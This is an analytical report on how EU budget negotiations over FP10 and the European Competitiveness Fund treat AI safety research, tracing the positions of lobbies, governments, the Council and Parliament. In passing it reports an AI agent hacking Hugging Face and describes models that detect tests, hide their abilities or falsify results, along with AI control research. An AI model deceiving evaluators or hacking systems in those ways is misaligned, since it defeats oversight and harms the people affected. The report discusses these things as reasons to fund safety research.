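DIGITALEUROPE's closest proposal to AI safety was an amendment on testing facilities, which it called essential for "safe and effective deployment" in real-world conditions. It also wanted digital products and services deployed with the fund's support to be transparent, interoperable and reliable wherever security or the smooth running of services depends on it. This would partly restore the kind of condition that the Commission left out, and would benefit, for example, a hospital buying diagnostic software. However, this requirement concerns products that are ready for use and would not fund research into why models fail.

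Some of the association's other requests would help safety researchers more directly:

- Applicants would sign a grant agreement within three months of the deadline, instead of seven.
- The Commission would use fewer lump sums, which DIGITALEUROPE considers unsuitable for joint projects with unpredictable costs.
- Restrictions in favour of EU organisations would have to be proportionate and strictly necessary. Researchers could then more easily share a new safety test with developers in the United States or Asia.
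- Projects would need strong safeguards for trade secrets. An AI company might be more willing to let outsiders examine its model, although it might also use the safeguards to delay an embarrassing result.

The *Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, an association of smaller technology companies, also supports the fund. It focuses on simpler access to EU money and on finance for start-ups.

### AI research networks and the EU's advisory committees

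Several AI research networks had reason to defend trustworthy AI because they had made it central to their identity. CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories founded in 2018 and now called CAIRNE, once proposed a large European project to make "trustworthy AI made in Europe" as well known as CERN. The research agenda that Adra (2025) presented in June 2025 includes the theme "Effective and Trustworthy General-Purpose ADR", where ADR stands for AI, data and robotics. Adra could bring this theme into future calls if its partnership continued after 2027. But the agenda is not a position on FP10, and none of the main networks, including ELLIS and euRobotics, appears to have published amendments that would protect safety research.

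The European Economic and Social Committee advises the EU on behalf of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups. In its opinion on the ECF, adopted on 3 December 2025 by 197 votes to none with two abstentions, it welcomed the fund and asked for a seat on the stakeholders' board (European Economic and Social Committee, 2025). It wanted every window to use the same basic award criteria, chiefly excellence, future orientation and economic potential. A safety project would probably do well on the first two and badly on the third.

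The European Economic and Social Committee's recommendations do not mention AI safety. This is a little surprising, because in its debate on the Commission's strategy for AI adoption, the committee stressed that AI must be "trustworthy, transparent and human-centric". It did not oppose reserving money in principle, since its opinion on the ECF asks for dedicated funding for water. It also proposed renaming the ECF the Competitiveness and Security Fund, with security in the broadest sense, which would make it easier to argue for work on preventing AI accidents.

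The EU's Committee of the Regions called for a separate AI Fund for local and regional authorities in its opinion on the ECF, according to EPP-CoR, the committee's centre-right group. The fund would aim to speed up the use of AI. A town council could use the money to buy a chatbot for its planning department, but probably not to test whether the chatbot gives residents false information.

### Who asked for AI safety research?

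The most specific request that concerns a framework programme comes from a submission to an expert group that was advising the Commission on Horizon Europe. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Horizon Europe evaluation*, the think tank asks for research by networks of institutions "toward a science of safe AI", under the heading for digital technology, industry and space. It suggests two problems for them to work on:

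- how to put a limit on the harm that a general-purpose AI agent could do to society, either with certainty or with a calculated probability;
- how people can continue to oversee such agents as they become more powerful.

A line like this in the specific programme would have given safety researchers much of what the Commission's text lacks. With it, officials could not have dismissed research on human control of AI as a minor part of digital technology. The think tank also asked for more long-term funding for laboratories and networks and less funding for individual projects, which would help safety teams keep their staff between grants.

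*AI Preparedness* is more ambitious about the science but less specific about the law. In it, the Centre for Future Generations asks the EU and its member states to spend significantly more on four subjects:

- interpretability research on a model's internal mechanisms;
- scalable alignment, or methods of aligning AI that still work when systems become much more capable;
- AI control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned;
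- training methods that stop people from removing a model's safeguards later.

The paper acknowledges nobody has yet shown that the last of these works. It rates the whole proposal as very urgent, politically realistic and easy to carry out, and names the ERC and the European Innovation Council as channels that can pay out money quickly.

They also recommend RAISE, a planned EU initiative for AI in science. In a separate submission on RAISE, the Centre for Future Generations argued that the initiative could make research on trustworthy AI more rigorous and help scientists in other fields use AI. The two goals would compete for the same money, and there are far more scientists who want to use AI than who study its safety.

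The Centre for Future Generations' largest proposal is a "CERN for AI", an international institution that would train its own models and develop safety methods for others to use. *Building CERN for AI* estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. This is about twice what FP10 would spend on all collaborative digital research in seven years, so member states and private partners would have to pay for much of it. The money would also cover advanced computing and AI applications, so only part of it would go to safety. *Frontier AI Initiative*, the think tank's paper on a related EU plan, warns against decision-making by consensus and points to the UK's AI Safety Institute as a partial model.

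Other advocates made related requests before the Commission published its proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *European Commission Manifesto* (2024) called for enough resources for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Compute for Good*, a report on European supercomputers, recommended giving the AI Office a computing budget to use at its discretion for evaluating frontier AI. It also recommended that supercomputing centres accept smaller AI projects, so that more people could take part in research on trustworthy AI.

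Neither document is about FP10 or the ECF. The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Pour Demain and SaferAI all work on AI policy in Europe, but neither they nor the main digital-rights groups appear to have published a submission on either proposal or on the EU's long-term budget. Some of them may have sent one of the 462 position papers or spoken to officials in private. They were most likely busy with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models were taking effect at the same time. A small policy team may reasonably care more about a law on AI than about a budget article.

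The AI incidents of 2026 do not seem to have changed this. The universities presented their demand for €200 billion about six weeks after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, but the takeaways from their event don't mention the hack. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations does argue that action is urgent because current AI systems already make largely autonomous cyberattacks possible and could help people design biological weapons. But it doesn't connect these dangers to an amendment that Parliament or the Council could adopt.

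### Why reserve money for safety research?

The economic argument for public funding is that companies will not pay for enough AI safety research. The Centre for Future Generations argues that firms and countries in a race put speed before safety, and that only public money can then pay for the research they neglect. The centre's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* makes the same point about competing states. Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness supports the general principle, though not for AI safety in particular. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's summary (2025), the report recommends spending EU money on public goods that matter for the EU's priorities and that governments and companies would otherwise undersupply.

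A method for detecting deception in AI models fits this description well. Once someone publishes it, every developer can use it, including those who didn't help fund it. People who never use AI would also benefit if it prevented an accident.

AI companies do pay for safety research, since customers want reliable products, and the think tank itself writes that such research often brings competitive advantages. To the extent that this is true, public money may only replace what companies would spend anyway. The case for public funding is much stronger for results that a company cannot sell or would rather not find, such as proof that its best-selling model should not be on the market.

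The think tank's main evidence of underinvestment is that only 2% of AI research is about safety. That doesn't show that the field is too small, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as safety. If the Commission spent the same 2% of FP10's collaborative digital research budget on AI safety, the field would get about €337 million over seven years, or €48 million a year.

The authors' comparison with medicine is less convincing. They write that drug companies spend about 90% of their research money on safety testing and quality assurance. But clinical trials also test whether a drug works, and companies run them because the law requires it. If anything, the example suggests that strict regulation of AI companies would produce more safety work than a research grant would. They are more convincing when they say that AI developers lack the kind of theory that lets engineers predict failures.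 A legal duty to test does not help much if nobody knows which test to run, and a company that only wants to comply has little reason to find out.

Supporters of more public research also argue that regulators need experts who do not depend on AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations writes that Europe cannot check the safety claims of foreign developers without research capacity of its own. It describes the AI Office as limited in its mandate, independence and budget. The Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, which supports this description.

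Even without a budget line in FP10, the Commission could also hire more evaluators or pay outside firms to test models. The same think tank recommends paying AI experts in government nearly as much as industry does. But the EU would be competing for a small number of experts, and a research programme can train more. If FP10 paid for forty doctoral students in AI evaluation in 2028, some could be working for regulators by 2032. Staff who have spent years building tests are also more likely to notice when a developer has chosen an easy test.

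The last argument for a reserved budget is that general calls for AI projects tend to favour applied work. Nobody seems to have made this argument about AI safety in these negotiations, but universities made a very similar complaint about the ECF. Aurora feared that early research would come under rules designed for start-ups and products. In its submission on Horizon Europe, the Centre for Future Generations warned that economic competitiveness could overshadow the programme's other aims.

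Instead of reserving a budget for safety research, the Commission could reserve money for early-stage research of every kind, as the universities would prefer, and let safety researchers compete for it. They would then not have to compete with companies whose products are nearly ready for sale. But they would still compete with thousands of researchers who want to make AI more capable and can more easily promise results that industry wants.

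### Why not?

None of these organisations argued specifically against a safety budget, probably because nobody had formally proposed one, but some of their general arguments about EU funding apply to it.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted to avoid a fixed list of technologies so that the EU could respond to new developments. The Commission kept its own text short for the same reason. The European Economic and Social Committee warned against "picking winners" among technologies, companies and value chains. Both concerns are serious in AI, where a method can become outdated within a year.

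The Centre for Future Generations scored its policy options against five possible futures, from one in which AI progress slows down to one in which AI systems fully automate their own improvement. It judged safety research to be valuable in all five, though less urgent if progress slows. On that view, uncertainty about the future of AI is a reason to commit to safety research. The scores reflect the opinions of the think tank's own evaluators, however, and another group might have ranked a power grid or a chip factory higher. Lawmakers could keep some flexibility by reserving money for a purpose, such as preventing serious harm from AI, and leaving the choice of methods to each work programme.

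A broad purpose would make relabelling easier. If the Commission reserved €50 million a year for AI safety, many teams would relabel their existing projects as safety research. The label is already used broadly. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08m*, an online post from 2025, gives examples of EU-funded AI safety research that range from risk modelling and accountability to driverless transport and robotics. These can all be useful, but a budget for AI safety could be used up on projects such as better sensors for delivery vans.

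Lawmakers could prevent this with a narrower definition, and the four subjects that the Centre for Future Generations lists would be a good start. But that list could also become outdated. The best compromise is probably to define the purpose in the law and the subjects in the work programme, and to use evaluators who can tell a safety project from an ordinary one. Officials would still have some room to stretch the definition.

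The same post also raises doubt about whether enough good applicants exist. It urged AI safety organisations to apply for EU calls that were already open and offered a webinar where they could find partners. If suitable money was available and the field still needed this much encouragement to apply, a lack of funds may not have been the main obstacle. A safety budget with few strong applicants would either go unspent or pay for weak projects. But an organisation has little reason to learn the EU's rules for a single call that may never come back. A small annual budget would give it time to find partners and prepare a good proposal.

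The final objection is that safety belongs in every AI project and a separate budget would let everyone else ignore it. DIGITALEUROPE and the Centre for Future Generations came closest to this view, though neither presented it as an objection. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the digital products that the fund helps to deploy to be reliable, and the Centre wanted all of Horizon Europe to be "safe and democratic by design". Engineers who think about safety from the start usually do a better job than those who call in an expert at the end. A safety condition on all projects would also reach far more people than a few specialised grants.

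A team building an AI assistant for doctors cannot be expected to solve alignment as well. It can run the available tests, fix the problems they reveal and report the results. But if the assistant behaves well only when it detects a test, the team will not find out unless someone else has had the time and money to develop a better test.

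## What did the member states argue, and what did the Council change?

The Council did not restore a dedicated line for safe or trustworthy AI. Ministers agreed their position on the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) on 16 June 2026 and on FP10 ten days later. They gave national governments much more power over the digital work programmes, but they left the calls for AI research inside the ECF and did not say what that research should achieve. The Council did put the words "ethical" and "human-centric" back into the FP10 regulation, in a recital mainly about how researchers use AI.

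Governments mostly argued about other things, above all who would control the new fund and how evenly to spread its money across the EU.

### What did governments ask for in 2025?

The Council Presidency, which chairs most Council meetings, passes to a different member state every six months. The country holding it collects comments from the other governments and writes compromise texts until enough of them can agree. Denmark held the Presidency in the second half of 2025 and Cyprus in the first half of 2026.

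The Council of the EU's *Member States comments on proposal for a Regulation* (2025) contains comments that 21 governments made in October 2025 on a Danish draft of the ECF's first three chapters, which cover its aims, governance and general funding tools. In their opening comments, Austria, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain did not mention AI. Germany mostly referred to comments it had already sent. Malta mentioned AI once, as a tool that could help officials process applications faster. None of these nine governments raised AI safety.

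The governments' silence on AI safety is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because the digital chapter was not part of this round. But governments also used the table to promote causes from other chapters. Italy asked for the environmental programme LIFE to stay separate, with its own budget, and Poland wanted to add food production to the title of the chapter on health and agriculture. A government that cared strongly about AI safety could have done the same.

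Most of the opening comments about research and work programmes concerned control:

- Spain wanted member states to vote on work programmes under the examination procedure, which lets a qualified majority block a draft. It also wanted strict limits on the Commission's power to adopt a programme by itself in a crisis or after a missed deadline.
- Malta wanted the same procedure for every policy window, and Greece complained about the "very limited participation" of member states in running the fund.
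- Ireland welcomed the examination procedure, which Denmark had already put into its draft.
- Austria wanted the law to define where research ends and deployment begins.
- Finland wanted governments to have a stronger role in designing the work programmes.

Austria's request matters for AI testing because a laboratory that examines frontier models does research when it invents a new test, but something closer to deployment when it runs that test for a regulator. Without a definition, the Commission could decide case by case whether such a laboratory should use the research budget or compete with data centres for the rest of the window's money.

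Finland came closest to challenging the Commission's preference for short laws. It argued that award criteria, the role of private finance and the link between the two programmes "cannot be left to be designed at the Work Programme level". The same reasoning would support naming AI safety in the regulation, although Finland was not referring to AI.

Malta asked for at least 30% of the ECF to be reserved for small and medium-sized companies, which would be about €70 billion of the €234.3 billion the Commission proposed.

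Ireland also supported a new general objective in the Danish draft, Article 3(ka), on helping to develop, implement and monitor EU legislation, because it would give the fund flexibility over seven years. The objective would strengthen AI safety researchers' argument that the ECF should pay for tests that help enforce the AI Act, since applying EU law would be part of the fund's overall purpose and not just mentioned in one paragraph of the digital chapter.

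*EU Member States want to be involved in governance* (Agence Europe, 2025) reports that industry ministers also called for a larger role in governing the fund at a meeting on 8 December, while Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner for industrial strategy, defended the Commission's need for flexibility. A second round of written comments that month, published by the Council of the EU, included the argument that the ECF must have health as a key objective because the EU's separate health programme would disappear. The same argument could have been made for trustworthy AI, since the Digital Europe Programme and its ethical requirements for AI would disappear too.

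### How did the FP10 drafts develop?

The Danish Council Presidency's draft of 26 November 2025 covered the part of FP10 that contains digital research. Article 11 of the specific programme still defined this research as the activities "described in Chapters IV to VII" of the ECF regulation. The Presidency had therefore kept the Commission's cross-reference and had not replaced the lost thematic annex.

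The Council replaced the Commission's long list of subjects for the Society component with a few broader tasks, including understanding the effects of "new technologies" on society. In June, ministers kept this task and dropped the Commission's phrase about helping society to accept technologies. A team that wants to measure how AI agents affect elections or public services would have a better legal basis than before, and officials would have less reason to treat public distrust of AI as the problem to solve. Interpretability and alignment research would still fit poorly within the component.

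A week later, Denmark circulated a draft of the whole specific programme, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Decision on establishing the Specific Programme* (2025). A new paragraph, Article 1(2a), also made the specific programme responsible for carrying out the research under the ECF's policy windows. Research ministries could have used it to claim more influence over AI calls. But the draft kept Article 4(3) in square brackets, which the Council uses for provisions it has not yet agreed. Article 4(3) puts the AI calls in the ECF's work programmes.

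By June, the specific programme no longer contained the new paragraph. A similar sentence remains in recital 36a of the FP10 regulation and in a bracketed part of its Article 1, so it has little force for now.

### The Cyprus Presidency's list of digital technologies

The Cyprus Presidency went into far more detail on AI than the Commission had. On 1 April 2026 it proposed a list of digital technologies that the ECF should support first, and national experts were due to discuss it on 15 April. Agence Europe's *Member States invited to examine key technologies* (2026) quotes the list at length. AI comes first and includes:

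- "AI models, algorithms and tools";
- digital twins that use AI;
- "sustainable AI";
- facilities for testing and experimenting with AI.

The only detail the Commission's article gave under "Artificial Intelligence" was AI Factories and Gigafactories. Cyprus moved these to a separate entry on supercomputing and data, so its AI entry was about the technology itself. This would help safety researchers a little, because a method for detecting deception in a language model is plainly an AI tool, and the testing facilities could include one for frontier models.

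However, the entry does not contain "safe", "trustworthy" or "human-centric". The only quality it calls for in AI is sustainability, which officials would probably read as lower energy use. A project to halve the electricity that models use would therefore fit the wording better than a project to make models honest.

Cyprus included subjects as specific as wide-bandgap semiconductor materials, radio spectrum monitoring and the repair of submarine cables, so a lack of space does not explain why AI evaluation is missing. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could still fund safety research, but it is slightly harder to argue for a subject that is not on a list of priorities.

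### What did ministers agree on the ECF?

The Council adopted its position on the ECF at a meeting of EU affairs ministers in Luxembourg on 16 June 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Partial General Approach*, 2026). National experts had met 40 times on the fund by then, and governments had failed to agree as recently as 10 June.

The main dispute was whether to fund the best projects or make sure that every region gets a share, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council still seeking agreement on European Competitiveness Fund*. Ministers settled on awarding money based on the quality of proposals, while the Commission monitors where it goes. By the end of the seven years, the money should not be excessively concentrated in a few places unless the distribution of industry and technology justifies it. This clause could matter to AI safety researchers because their field is small,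 and a few strong groups in a few cities could easily win most of its grants.

The cover note to the agreed text, the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), summarises the main changes to the Commission's proposal. They concern governance, links with other programmes, investment guarantees, smaller companies, defence and space. The summary includes no change to the digital window.

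Ministers protected some subjects covered by programmes that the fund would absorb. Science|Business' *Council agreement on Competitiveness Fund would give EU governments a central role* reports that, under the agreement, the fund should support "all areas covered by the Life programme", and the Commission should consider continuing earlier health work that no other EU programme covers. The article does not mention a similar promise for Digital Europe. A sentence like the one for LIFE could have kept trustworthy AI in the fund without a new definition or a reserved sum.

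### Governments would gain power over AI calls

The most important change for AI research is to the procedure for adopting digital work programmes. The Commission proposed the weaker advisory procedure, but the Council's ECF text uses the examination procedure throughout. Under the examination procedure, at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, could reject a draft.

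This is a useful safeguard but a clumsy way to promote a small subject. Suppose the Netherlands and Ireland wanted a call on evaluating general-purpose models and the Commission left it out. They could not add it themselves, and would have to find 13 other governments willing to reject the entire digital programme, including its money for chips and supercomputers. Governments could also use this power against safety research, if enough of them thought the Commission was spending too much on it.

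Influence would probably matter more earlier, when the Commission sets its multiannual priorities. The Council wants an ECF General Committee of national representatives to advise on those priorities and to hold joint meetings with the FP10 committee on collaborative research.

Under Article 17b of the specific programme, the Council of the EU also wants the process to begin with foresight reports, analyses from an observatory of emerging technologies and evidence from stakeholders. AI safety organisations could therefore submit evidence on gaps in AI evaluation and then ask a few governments to raise it at a joint meeting, without having to persuade a majority to block anything. A simple majority of member states could also request an extra meeting of the FP10 committee, for example after a serious AI accident.

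The joint meetings would also include research officials, since the national representatives on the fund might be experts on chip factories who know nothing about AI alignment.

### Did the Council move research calls out of the ECF?

Universities had asked for separate work programmes for research, but Article 15(3a) of the Council of the EU's text of the FP10 regulation requires the Commission to plan research on competitiveness in "a specific dedicated part" of the European Competitiveness Fund's work programmes. Article 11(1)(-a) of the specific programme repeats the rule. Neither provision is in the brackets that mark undecided text, so ministers had agreed on both. The Council's position may conflict with that of Parliament, which was considering separate work programmes for research.

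According to Science|Business, ministers limited the effect of the arrangement by adding that Horizon Europe's rules, including those on award criteria and evaluation committees, should apply to these calls. Evaluators would then judge a study of deceptive models as research rather than by criteria designed for industrial investment. The arrangement would affect which topics the Commission chooses more than how experts score proposals.

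### Where does AI appear in the FP10 texts of June 2026?

Ministers approved the FP10 regulation and the specific programme on 26 June 2026, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). The specific programme does not mention AI. The Council of the EU added one passage on AI to the regulation, recital 29a, in which it calls for the "responsible, ethical, and human-centric use" of AI.

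The recital is mainly about problems such as scientists who rely on invented references or applicants who let a chatbot write their proposals, although at first it looks like the wording that the Commission had left out. It refers to the EU's strategy for AI in science and to its guidelines on using generative AI in research. It also asks the Commission to keep monitoring the quality of proposals and to look for better ways of evaluating them.

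The recital goes further in one phrase, which states that the Commission should give priority to "rigorous monitoring of the use and impacts of AI technologies". Supporters of AI safety could cite this to justify a study of how AI agents behave in laboratories, for instance whether they falsify results when an experiment fails. Such a study would serve research integrity and AI safety equally well. The recital offers much less support for work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and like any recital it is not binding.

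The table applies the four tests of a dedicated line to each version.

| Version | Safety named? | Reserved sum? | Own calls? | Condition on AI projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish drafts on collaborative research and work programmes, November and December 2025 | No, only a reference to the ECF's chapters | No | Not required | No |
| Cyprus's list of digital technologies, April 2026 | No, but it names AI models, tools and testing facilities | No | No, it only sets priorities | No |
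| ECF position, 16 June 2026 | Not among the main changes in the cover note | Not among the main changes; amounts still open | Not among the main changes | Not among the main changes |
| FP10 regulation, 26 June 2026 | Only the ethical and human-centric use of AI, in a recital | No | Not for AI | General rules on ethics and research security |
| Specific programme, 26 June 2026 | No, and it does not mention AI | No | Not required | No |

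The Council was willing to require special calls for other subjects. In Article 5 of the FP10 regulation, it kept the Commission's calls for social sciences and humanities and added "dedicated calls" for dual-use technologies. The dual-use calls might fund a team that tests whether AI models can break into computer networks. They would be less suitable for research with no obvious military use, such as a study of whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

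### Would the new security rules make AI safer?

The Council's nearest equivalent to a safety condition is Article 21a of the FP10 regulation, on research security. Participants would have to take proportionate security measures throughout a project, where relevant. The Commission could ask applicants to assess their own security risks and submit a plan for managing them, and it could reject or end projects that break the rules.

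The Council's definition of research security covers three dangers: critical knowledge reaching people who could use it against the EU, such as a foreign army; foreign interference in research; and the use of technology to undermine the EU's values and fundamental rights. All three concern what people might do with research, so the definition does not cover an AI system that pursues the wrong goal without any help from a hostile government.

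The rules could still prevent some harm from AI. Researchers who train a model to find weaknesses in software would need to consider who might steal the model. A team that collects dangerous questions about biology to test chatbots would have to store them safely. But a developer could take all these precautions and still release a model that nobody can reliably control.

The article could also mean more work and fewer partners for safety researchers, since it still allows organisations with foreign owners or managers to be excluded in exceptional cases.

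The general ethics rules in Article 22 have hardly changed and do not require any test of an AI system. The Commission could still add such a requirement to a work programme under Article 21(12a), but for digital research the requirement would now have to pass the examination procedure.

### Smaller changes that could help safety researchers

Several changes with no connection to AI would make FP10 a better programme for a small research field.

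The Commission wanted open topics by default, but in Article 15(2a) the Council asks for a balance between open calls and "predefined topics from strategic areas". Officials could therefore write a topic on evaluating general-purpose models and stay within the spirit of the regulation. Like the Commission, the Council wants short topics and fewer that fund only one project. A call that could fund three or four safety projects would fit well, if enough good teams applied.

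The Council's text would make it harder to end a grant once a project has started. The Commission had asked for the power to do so if the project "has lost its policy relevance". The Council's Article 21(11) allows it only if the project is unlikely to reach its objectives, or to reach them on time. The Commission would have to hear the project's coordinator first, and would also have to inform the national committee. For example, universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn could hire doctoral students to study AI models that detect when they are being tested, without worrying that new political priorities would end the grant halfway through.

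The Council also softened the Commission's preference for lump sums. A call for proposals could still offer reimbursement of actual costs if the nature of the work justified it, as it might for experiments on large AI models.

The Council would also change the rules for partnerships with industry. The Commission proposed requiring partners to contribute at least as much as the EU. The Council keeps this rule for partnerships that have their own legal body. For those based on a memorandum, like the current one on AI, data and robotics, it only asks the Commission to obtain as large a contribution as possible. Partnerships would also have to stay open to organisations of all types and sizes. A university institute or a non-profit could therefore join more easily and argue for safety research, though large companies would probably still have more staff to send to meetings.

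Governments would help choose the partnerships from the start. A partnership would normally need public bodies from at least ten member states, twice as many as the Commission proposed, or private members that represent a large part of their field. A new partnership on AI safety would struggle to meet either condition. Making safety a larger theme within a partnership on AI would be more realistic.

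### What did the Council decide about money?

The Council decided almost nothing about the budget. The Commission's figures, including the €16.854 billion for collaborative digital research, are still in brackets, which means they have not been agreed. Governments that pay more into the EU budget than they receive usually want a smaller one, and ministers responsible for research or industry could not settle its size by themselves.

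The brackets also cover several rules that would affect AI safety researchers:

- the full funding rate for universities, non-profits and small companies;
- the award criteria for FP10 projects;
- the EU preference rules, which could restrict foreign participation and the sharing of results;
- the accelerated procedures that FP10 would take over from the ECF.

Elsewhere in the regulation, ministers agreed to set limits but not how high they should be. The text uses "X%" as a placeholder for the ceilings on partnerships, defence projects of the European Innovation Council and the construction of research facilities. Ministers could have included a share for AI safety in the same way and argued about its size later, but they did not propose one.

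The Council of the EU wants each policy window of the ECF to deliver a minimum percentage of its support through the fund's investment instrument. This bracketed addition could reduce the money available for grants. The instrument mainly offers guarantees and other finance for companies and investors. A company that sells AI auditing software could benefit, but a five-person non-profit in Vienna that publishes its tests for free could not, because it would have no income to repay a loan or give an investor a return.

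The leaders of the 27 countries adopted conclusions on the budget on 15 October (European Council, 2026) but had still not agreed on the amounts by the end of November. If they applied the 10% cut in November's draft deal to every programme, collaborative digital research would lose about €1.7 billion. AI safety research has no sum of its own, so it would have to compete for a smaller budget with subjects that the law does name.

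## What did the European Parliament change, and what is still to be agreed?

The European Parliament's industry and research committee wants a bigger FP10, with independent experts helping to decide what it funds. The committee adopted its positions on FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) on 10 November 2026. Press reports of the votes mention no dedicated line for safe or trustworthy AI in either position. For AI safety researchers, the most important question is probably who would write the calls for AI research, on which Parliament and the Council have been diverging.

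### What worried members in 2025?

In February 2025, before the Commission had published its proposals, the committee made its main demand, that FP10 remain an independent programme. The demand was in a non-binding report that passed by 67 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs blueprint to boost Europe's research and innovation*. Christian Ehler, the German centre-right member who led the work, argued that moving FP10 into a competitiveness fund would tie research money to short-term political aims and harm fundamental research.

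The Commission kept FP10 as a separate law but wanted to plan collaborative research, including research on AI, in the ECF's work programmes. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, presented the proposal to the committee on 16 October 2025. Members raised concerns about governance, simplification and the mixing of civilian and military research, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*.

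All three matter to AI safety researchers. The governance rules determine who picks the AI topics. Simpler rules would help a five-person non-profit more than a company with its own grants office. The rules on military research could determine who pays for studies of AI-assisted hacking.

### Who wrote Parliament's drafts?

For each law, Parliament appoints one or more rapporteurs, members who draft the committee's position and then lead the negotiations. Ehler is rapporteur for the FP10 regulation and shares the role for the ECF with Dan Nica, a Romanian Social Democrat. *Draft report on the proposal for a Council decision* (Repasi, 2026) covers the specific programme. Other members had until 9 April to propose amendments to the two FP10 drafts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026).

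The committee approved all three positions by large majorities, according to The Brussels Times' coverage of FP10 and its article on the ECF, *MEPs back €30b budget increase to tackle EU’s critical energy and defence* (2026).

| Law | Rapporteurs | Draft | Committee vote, 10 November 2026 | Vote to open negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP10 regulation | Christian Ehler | March 2026 | 67 for, 1 against, 18 abstentions | 65 for, 18 against, 2 abstentions |
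| Specific programme | René Repasi | March 2026 | 66 for, 1 against, 19 abstentions | None, as Parliament only gives an opinion |
| ECF regulation | Christian Ehler and Dan Nica | April 2026 | 61 for, 13 against, 12 abstentions | 56 for, 26 against, 4 abstentions |

### What did Ehler's FP10 draft contain on AI?

In *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation*, Ehler (2026) argued that the EU treaties require the regulation to set out the broad lines of FP10's activities, and he added an annex to do this. The Commission had dropped the thematic annexes of the current programme. Lawmakers could use the new annex to describe AI research. One of its headings is "Digital Leadership and Infrastructure", but Ehler had not yet written the text under any of the headings. None of his amendments to FP10's recitals, objectives or budget mentions AI.

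Ehler's annex would be a good place to restore the current wording on explainable and human-controlled AI. The wording would also be better protected there, because the annex would be part of a regulation that needs Parliament's approval. The current wording is in a Council decision, on which Parliament only gives an opinion.

Ehler did not reserve money for AI either. He proposed €220 billion for FP10, including €95.4 billion for Competitiveness and Society, and left the amount for digital research blank. Each part of FP10 would have its own line in the EU's annual budget, so Parliament could see how much went to digital research each year. He extended the Commission's special calls for social sciences and humanities to the arts and the cultural and creative industries, but not to AI.

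A lack of lobbying by AI safety organisations may explain some of this. Ehler declared input from more than 100 organisations, including DIGITALEUROPE, CESAER, two hydropower groups and a hyperloop programme. None of them is an AI safety organisation, and the main European AI research networks are not on the list either.

Ehler would probably need persuading to support a small budget for AI safety. He wrote that FP10 must not spread money "thinly across too many topics just to please everyone", and he opposed diverting research funds to ad hoc priorities. Both objections could apply to such a budget. Its supporters could answer that he also wanted topics with clear European added value, and that every member state could use a published method for testing AI models.

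### How would Ehler's experts write AI calls?

Ehler wanted to take the planning of collaborative research back from the ECF. Under his draft, an AI call would come about in five steps:

1. Lawmakers give an amount to digital research in the FP10 regulation.
2. The Commission adopts a three-year work programme with general priorities and a budget for each. A qualified majority of member states could block it.
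3. Full-time teams of experts write calls within those priorities, with guidance from new expert councils.
4. Independent outside experts evaluate the proposals.
5. The team that wrote the call supports the winning projects and puts those with common interests in touch with each other.

The last year of each work programme would overlap with the first year of the next. Three programmes, for 2028–2030, 2030–2032 and 2032–2034, would therefore cover all of FP10.

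The second step could reserve money for AI safety even if the law does not. If the Commission made human control of advanced AI a priority, it would have its own budget for three years. The universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn could then hire doctoral students to study models that detect when they are being tested, and still have time to apply for a second project. If the first work programme left safety out, it might not have another chance at a budget until 2030, though the experts could still write a call for safety research under a broader priority, such as advanced AI.

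Ehler argued for this system mainly as a guard against "incumbency bias", in which established companies steer public money towards their existing business. He cited the economist Philippe Aghion, whose research links such bias to weaker long-term growth. The danger is plausible in AI, since a company whose chatbot misleads its users has little reason to lobby for research on deception. But experts also have interests, and a team recruited mainly from laboratories that build larger models might write funding calls for larger models.

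Several smaller changes in Ehler's draft would also help safety researchers:

- He restored the distinction between types of project and added "research actions", which consist mainly of basic research. A call on interpretability could then exclude companies preparing a product launch.
- His "Fast Track to Excellence" would be a permanently open call for small projects by small consortia. It would have no set topics, and evaluators would judge only excellence. The three universities could apply as soon as their plan was ready.
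- FP10 would pay for work on technical standards. Companies can use EU standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, so researchers could get help with turning a good safety test into one.
- Parliament or the Council could veto the Commission's framework for restricting participation on security grounds. This might prevent unnecessary limits on cooperation with foreign AI developers.

Ehler also defined the "moonshots" more strictly. Each would need a specific, measurable objective, a deadline and support from member states. The Commission's "next generation AI" moonshot has none of these yet. If officials had to set a measurable objective for it, they could include a safety target, for example that independent testers must be able to detect whether the system hides its abilities.

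Finally, he proposed moving all or part of seven articles from the specific programme into the FP10 regulation. They include Article 4, under which the Commission would plan AI calls in the ECF's work programmes, and Article 7, on the independence of the European Research Council (ERC). Parliament would then have an equal say with the Council on both, instead of only giving its opinion.

### What did the committee adopt on FP10?

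The committee asked for €200 billion in current prices, or €177 billion in 2025 prices. That is €25 billion more than the Commission proposed but €20 billion less than Ehler's draft. Ehler had taken the draft's figure from an expert group led by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese research minister. He defended the €200 billion as the amount recommended in the Draghi report, and the EPP Group's *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (2026) makes the same argument for the centre-right members.

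The committee also wanted a high-level council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society. According to The Brussels Times, the council would advise on priorities, partnership topics and how to distribute money, and would help draft calls for proposals. Ehler's draft had two new councils, so the committee seems to have simplified his plan. The report of the vote does not mention the full-time expert teams he had proposed.

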